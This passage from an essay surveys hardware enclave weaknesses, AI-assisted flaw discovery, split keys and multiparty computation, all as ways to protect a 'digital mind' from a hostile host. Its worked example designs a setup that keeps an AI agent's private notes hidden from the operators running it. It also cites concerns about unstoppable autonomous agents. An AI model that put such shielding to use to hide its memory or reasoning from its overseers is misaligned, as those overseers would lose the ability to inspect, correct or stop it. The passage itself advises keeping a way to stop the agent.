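Fortanix, which sells products based on SGX, argues that the attacks are hard to carry out, that the attacker first needs some access to the machine, and that a program is far safer in SGX than outside it. Intel's employees found 144 of the 236 flaws Intel published in 2019, and Fortanix says fixes are often ready before the public hears of a flaw. It adds that researchers have broken the processors underneath SGX but not the SGX architecture itself.

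More recent attacks have weakened that last claim. Intel chose to leave out protection against old data when it redesigned SGX for large servers, and DDRop exploits the omission. The distinction probably wouldn't matter to a mind, since its thoughts leak either way.

The critics expect the failures to continue. Dark Reading's *Foreshadow, SGX & the Failure of Trusted Execution* (2018) describes a "constant cycle of break, fix, and break again" and blames it on enclaves sharing hardware with other programs. It also notes that an attack may be very hard to design but easy to use widely once written. This weakens the argument from difficulty, because a host can use attacks that others have written. Unmitigated Risk shares much of this criticism but considers enclaves a significant improvement against curious administrators and software attacks.

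Vendors also disagree about whose record is worse. Intel (2026) says AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. The table also shows more breaks for SEV-SNP than for TDX, but Intel is comparing itself with a competitor, and a company that looks harder for its own flaws will report more of them.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fortanix is right that a business gains from using an enclave and that most of the flaws have repairs. But the critics have the stronger case when a mind fears its host. A patient host needs only one successful attack to copy the mind, and a later repair would protect new secrets but not undo the copying.

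### AI systems that look for flaws

AI may speed up both attacks and repairs. Google used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its second review of TDX. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* lists five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements from the whole review. Swidowski and colleagues specifically credit Gemini with finding one bug, which a person also found independently. The bug existed only in test versions of the TDX module, so it put no customers at risk.

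A year later, AI systems did better on server firmware. EDK II is open-source code that many manufacturers use in their BIOS. In May 2026, a Gemini-based system at Google found a serious flaw in EDK II's network-boot software that dated from April 2008. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September, working only from the source code, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026).

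This flaw doesn't break an enclave by itself, because enclaves aren't supposed to trust the BIOS. But Fabricked and Mior both need control of the BIOS, so an outsider who took over a server's start-up might get closer to the control that a host already has. ThreatRoundup found no reports of real attacks, although exploit code was already public.

Researchers are also automating the search for flaws in processors. *μRL* (2025) found new leaky instruction sequences on Intel chips. *TREVEX* (2026) tested 20 processor designs and found a new attack on AMD chips that even a malicious website could use to steal data. *uGen* (2026) uses language-model agents to produce demonstrations of processor attacks, and *ProcReverser* (2026) uses them to work out how undocumented processors behave. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) applies language models to finding side channels and describes itself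 as the first systematic study of this approach.

*AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery*, from Arteris, a company that sells chip-design technology, discusses whether AI will find bugs in hardware as it has in software, where a single model found 271 previously unknown bugs in the Firefox browser. None of the breaks in the table is publicly credited to an AI system working alone. That may change quickly, since both vendors' firmware is partly open and AI systems have already found old mistakes in such code.

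Installing repairs may not speed up as much as finding flaws does. Developers added the EDK II fix to the shared code on 15 October 2026, five months after Google's system found the flaw. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) reports that the server maker HPE dated its repaired BIOS versions 11 to 13 November, and that Anthropic expected the whole rollout to take months.

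In the earlier formula, the share of time exposed depends on $r \times D$, so it wouldn't change if AI doubled the rate of breaks and halved the time each stayed usable. But the chance of at least one break in a given year depends only on $r$. Doubling $r$ from 0.5 to 1 would raise that chance from 39% to 63%. A host that was ready to act would benefit from this increase no matter how quickly each break was repaired.

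AI could eventually lower the rate if vendors used it to find flaws before they manufactured a chip. That would help minds that moved to the new chips, but it couldn't protect encrypted backups whose keys had already leaked from the old ones.

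## Choosing protections that do not rest on one enclave

A guardian who expects enclaves to keep failing can add protections that still work when an enclave fails. These range from renting a whole machine to using cryptography that doesn't require a trusted chip.

### A machine of its own

Renting a whole server keeps out other customers and lets the guardian have hyperthreading turned off without slowing down anyone else. It costs more than renting a share of a server and does not keep out the host.

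The host can still start its own virtual machines on the same hardware as the mind, as researchers did to defeat TDX's defence against single-stepping. Attestation reports describe only the mind's virtual machine, so the guardian has to trust the host's claim that no others are running there.

### Who holds the hardware

A guardian could buy the server and keep it in its own building. The guardian would then take over the old host's control of the software and access to the hardware, so the mind would have to trust the guardian instead.

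It may be safer for one organisation to run the server's software and another to guard the building. The published interposer attacks all need both control of the software and physical access to the server's memory modules, so neither organisation could carry one out alone. The organisation that runs the software could still attack the enclave through page faults, cache timing and any unrepaired processor flaw.

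A remote verifier also needs to know that the machine is in that building. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that an attestation report identifies the chip and the software but not the location. It compares two designs for what it calls Proof of Cloud, a cryptographic proof that the hardware belongs to a known data-centre operator.

Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, is simpler. When the operator installs a machine, the machine generates an identity, and the operator signs a token confirming that this identity is in its inventory. The hardware includes the identity in every attestation report, and the verifier checks that it matches a signed token.

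*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes the other design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a security chip, and checks that this evidence and the processor's describe the same machine. It also times the replies, because a host that relayed the questions to a distant machine would take longer to answer. On suitable hardware, DCEA can confirm that the hypervisor is the expected one, which would make it harder for a host to install one modified to record page faults. Intel's version doesn't check the hypervisor, but it is easier to deploy.

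Both designs depend on trusting the data centre's operator. Flashbots' verification software can now check that a machine belongs to Google Cloud, and Flashbots says the hosting provider has to be part of the trust model. If the mind's host owns the data centre, a valid proof only confirms that the adversary has the machine. A dishonest operator could also take a machine out of the building. According to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, the machine would keep passing the check until the token expired or the operator updated its inventory, so a guardian should ask for tokens that expire quickly.

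An alliance of smaller companies, also named Proof of Cloud, inspects machines in person. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* describes members visiting professional data centres and linking each machine's hardware identifier to its location. The effort was still small in December 2025, when zkVerify (2025) expected a sixth machine within weeks.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple combined several of these ideas in a service that runs AI models too large for its phones. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original version, announced in 2024, which ran only on Apple's chips. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this process.

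The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and they delete a user's data after answering. Apple can't secretly edit its public log of production builds, and it publishes the software itself within 90 days.

Apple also tries to stop an attacker from steering a particular person's request to a compromised server. The phone leaves identifying details out of the request, a relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and only a few servers can decrypt each request. An attacker who controlled one server would see a small, random sample of requests.

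These measures protect users from Apple's staff and from most intruders, but less well from Apple as a company, because Apple designs the chips, signs the software and certifies the servers. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that outsiders can't verify Apple's hardware process.

A digital mind would get less from the random choice of server than a phone user does. Suppose an attacker controls one server in 1,000. A single request has a 0.1% chance of reaching it, and the user loses only that request. A mind that moved to a random server every day would expose its whole memory the first time it landed on the bad one, and the chance of that within a year is

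$$1 - 0.999^{365} \approx 0.31.$$

Moving less often lowers the chance but gives the attacker more time to find out where the mind is.

A mind also needs lasting memory, so it can't rely on servers that retain no data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent memory for Google's competing service that works across a user's devices. Such a memory makes an agent more useful, but it leaves data on the server that a later attacker could steal.

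In June 2026 Apple extended its service to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple doesn't rely on the enclave alone to stop side channels. Apple treats the host's operating system and firmware as part of the trusted computing base, so they have to meet the same rules on publication and privileged access as the software inside the enclave. This may be Apple's most useful idea for protecting a digital mind, because the operator of a host that can run only published software can't secretly add a tool for recording page faults. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

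Published software can still contain mistakes. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Apple's service that let an attacker write files with full privileges while a server was starting, then redirect the server's operating data to a machine the attacker controlled. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists it as a possible leak of sensitive information and gives the repaired version. Apple paid $150,000 to the researcher, who found the flaw using the test environment that Apple provides to outsiders. The openness worked as intended, but only after the flawed code was in use.

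### Splitting a key between makers

A key can be divided so that no single enclave holds it. Let $K$ be the key to a mind's stored state. The guardian picks two random numbers, $R_1$ and $R_2$, as long as the key, and calculates

$$R_3 = K \oplus R_1 \oplus R_2.$$

Each number goes to an enclave from a different maker. Combining all three gives $K$, but any two of them look completely random.

Signal's system for recovering users' keys uses a more elaborate scheme based on this principle. Connell and colleagues chose three kinds of enclave at three cloud companies because independent organisations that are both reliable and trustworthy are hard to find and expensive. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year. An initial version was already serving millions of people when Connell and colleagues published their paper in July 2024.

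Signal also can't read old secrets by installing altered software, because a new version of the server program starts without the old data. The user's device checks the new version and decides whether to store the secret with it. A mind's guardian could do the same.

If the enclaves fail independently and an attacker has a 0.2 chance of breaking each one, the chance of breaking all three is $0.2^3 = 0.008$. But TEE.fail and DDRop both worked against Intel and AMD machines, and De Meulemeester and colleagues trace DDRop to the lack of a freshness guarantee in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. The table shows how much such shared weaknesses matter, and its last column covers the extreme case in which Intel's and AMD's enclaves always fail together.

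| Shares needed to rebuild the key | Chance of theft if all three are independent | Chance of theft if Intel and AMD fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Any two | 0.104 | 0.2 |

A guardian might prefer the second row, because losing any one share in the first destroys the key. Signal's users usually have another copy on their phones, but a mind that was switched off when its key was lost might never run again. But if Intel and AMD fail together, the second row is no better than a single enclave. Keeping a spare copy of each share in a sealed hardware module would be a better way to prevent accidental loss.

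The true figures probably lie between the two columns. Software flaws such as XCA's Mior and the one in *SKYFALL* affect only AMD, so they would reveal one share. An interposer attack would need access to both Microsoft's and Google's buildings. The third share is at Amazon, whose Nitro enclaves Ethereum IPTF lists as offering no protection from the cloud provider, because Amazon controls the hypervisor that isolates them. All three companies are American, so a mind worried about governments should also keep a share in another country.

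A patient attacker can collect the shares years apart. At the illustrative rate of 0.5 breaks a year for each maker, the chance that all three suffer at least one in ten years is $0.993^3$, or about 98%. The guardian can prevent this by regularly choosing new random numbers that combine to the same key and having the enclaves erase the old ones. A share stolen before the change can't be combined with one stolen after it. With a change every year, the attacker needs all three breaks in the same year. The chance of that is about $0.39^3 \approx 0.06$ in any one year and 46% over ten years. More frequent changes help further only if flaws are also repaired faster, since a flaw that stays open for six months would reveal each new share too.

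Splitting a running mind is much harder. An enclave has to combine the shares before it can decrypt the mind, and from then on the mind's memory is in one place. Putting half the mind on an Intel machine and half on an AMD machine wouldn't give the same protection, because each half would be readable on its own. An attacker who broke into either machine's enclave would get the half it held and every signal that half received from the other.

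### Enclaves that outsiders can inspect

Academic researchers have designed enclaves without secret parts. Sanctum, published by Costan, Lebedev and Devadas at MIT in 2016, gives each enclave its own section of the shared cache and control of its own page table. These measures close two of the leaks that Intel and AMD leave for programmers to prevent. Keystone, from the University of California, Berkeley, is an open-source kit for building enclaves on RISC-V chips, with a small trusted program whose code anyone can read.

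Open designs are easier to verify mathematically, but a proof applies only to a model of the chip. In 2017 Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues published computer-checked proofs that models of Sanctum and SGX kept an enclave's data secret from specified kinds of attacker. A year later, the Foreshadow attack read the entire memory of real SGX enclaves. The proofs were still correct, but the models didn't include speculative execution, which the attack exploited.

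Other teams have since proved properties of the trusted software itself, both for Microsoft Research's Komodo project and for an early version of the firmware for Arm's enclaves. Such proofs generally assume the hardware works as described, and do not cover physical attacks or most timing leaks. They would benefit a mind mainly by ruling out many ordinary programming mistakes, such as the ones Google found in TDX.

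No large cloud company appears to rent machines based on Sanctum or Keystone. Arm intends its architecture for commercial chips, but a buyer would still have to ask whether the proof covers the firmware version on sale.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest combining open hardware and software with physical unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips. The manufacturer wouldn't have to install such a key or keep a copy. The mind would still have to trust that the factory built the published design.

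### Cryptography without a trusted chip

Secure multiparty computation keeps data divided even while computers work on it, which a split key can't do. Each secret number $x$ is split into three random-looking pieces, with $x = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and each of three servers holds one piece. To add two secrets, each server adds its own pieces. To multiply or compare them, the servers must exchange messages that reveal nothing by themselves.

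In the strongest version, only one of the servers has to be honest. The host of a dishonest server can use any side channel and still find only the pieces that server holds. An honest server could also refuse to repeat a step, so the others couldn't rewind or copy the mind without it. Faster versions require most of the servers to be honest.

Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which computes an encrypted answer from encrypted data without decrypting anything. But someone has to hold the decryption key, and that person could read the mind. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* adds that the method doesn't stop a malicious server from running the wrong computation, and that guarding against this would take a separate proof of correctness. The host could still rewind the mind to an earlier state, though it couldn't read the answers.

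Both methods avoid the chip vendor's flaws and back doors, as long as the key holder or the honest server is safe from them too. However, *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* describes them as practical for sums and other simple calculations but far too slow for training advanced AI models. Its neural-network example dates from 2021 and isn't a good guide to speeds in 2026. The paper reports that many workloads take 20% to 100% longer in an enclave than outside one.

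The delay between servers limits speed however fast the chips are. Suppose a language model has 80 layers, each layer needs ten exchanges of messages, and each exchange takes a millisecond. One token then takes at least 800 milliseconds. A model that normally writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so it would run about 40 times slower even if the cryptographic arithmetic took no time. An emulation that updated its neurons every tenth of a simulated millisecond, again with ten exchanges per update, would run at least 100 times slower than a brain. Putting the servers in one room would reduce the delay, but one burglar could then reach them all.

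### Limiting what one break reveals

Multiparty computation and enclaves can protect each other. If each server processes its pieces of the data inside an enclave from a different maker, an attacker who breaks one enclave gets random-looking numbers, and a dishonest operator has to break its own enclave before it can read its pieces. Ethereum IPTF considers enclaves without such backing acceptable only for trials and low-value operations. For anything else, it recommends splitting the keys and, where someone has to check the results, adding zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its data.

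A mind could get part of this benefit at normal speed by encrypting its older memories in many separate parts. Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and the split-key service releases the keys to at most 50 of them a day. An attacker who took over the enclave would get whatever was already in memory but would need 20 days to fetch the rest, and the guardian might notice the unusual requests before then. The limit works like Signal's limit on PIN guesses. This approach wouldn't protect a language model's weights or an emulated brain's connections, because the mind needs most of those all the time.

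Old backups need similar treatment. Signal's newer backup service replaces each user's encrypted archive every day, so deleted messages soon drop out of the backup. A hostile host could keep the archives it was meant to replace. Each of a mind's backups should therefore have its own key, which the guardian should destroy once a newer backup is safe.

### Two worked choices

Consider first a language-model agent that exists today and keeps private notes between conversations. A reasonable arrangement would be:

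- a whole TDX server with cryptographic integrity turned on and a protected GPU
- a data centre whose owner doesn't run the server's software, with short-lived location tokens
- published and attested host software, as in Apple's service
- a data-oblivious tokenizer and replies padded to fixed sizes
- a key to the notes split between three makers and changed every month

Each part exists in some form, though nobody appears to have combined them all for one agent. The guardian should also keep a way to stop the agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems could create autonomous agents that nobody can stop. An agent that held all its own keys and could pay for new machines would come closer to being unstoppable.

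The second case, a hypothetical emulation of a human brain, would need more than 20,000 GPUs, so its guardian would have to look after a whole hall of machines. Ethereum IPTF advises against enclaves when the threats include a state with physical access, or when the secrets must outlast the hardware's security. Both conditions would probably apply to an emulation. Its main protection should therefore be a building that the guardian controls, with separate organisations responsible for the guards and the software.

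Enclaves would still help there against individual technicians. A single compromised GPU would expose only about one part in 20,000 of the connections, although a flaw in that GPU model would affect all the GPUs. The emulation should update every neuron at each step if its guardian can afford it. It should also use counting devices like Christiano's, from several makers, to prevent rewinding.

| Adversary | What the agent leaves exposed | What the emulation leaves exposed |
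|---|---|---|
| Another customer | Very little | Very little |
| Whoever runs the software | Untested side channels, and memory whenever a new flaw appears | The same, plus power use across the hall |
| Whoever guards the building | Encrypted memory traffic; everything if they work with the software's operator | The same, for each machine they can reach |
| Chip vendor | Everything, with the operator's help | Everything, with help from inside the building |
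| State | Everything, if it can compel the operator and either the vendor or the building's owner | The same, and a hall of machines is hard to hide or move |

If the only building available belonged to a host the emulation feared, none of these arrangements would make it safe to run there. The guardian could store the emulation encrypted, keep the key elsewhere, and wait for a better place to run it. The emulation would miss whatever happened in the meantime, but the host would have no running mind to observe.
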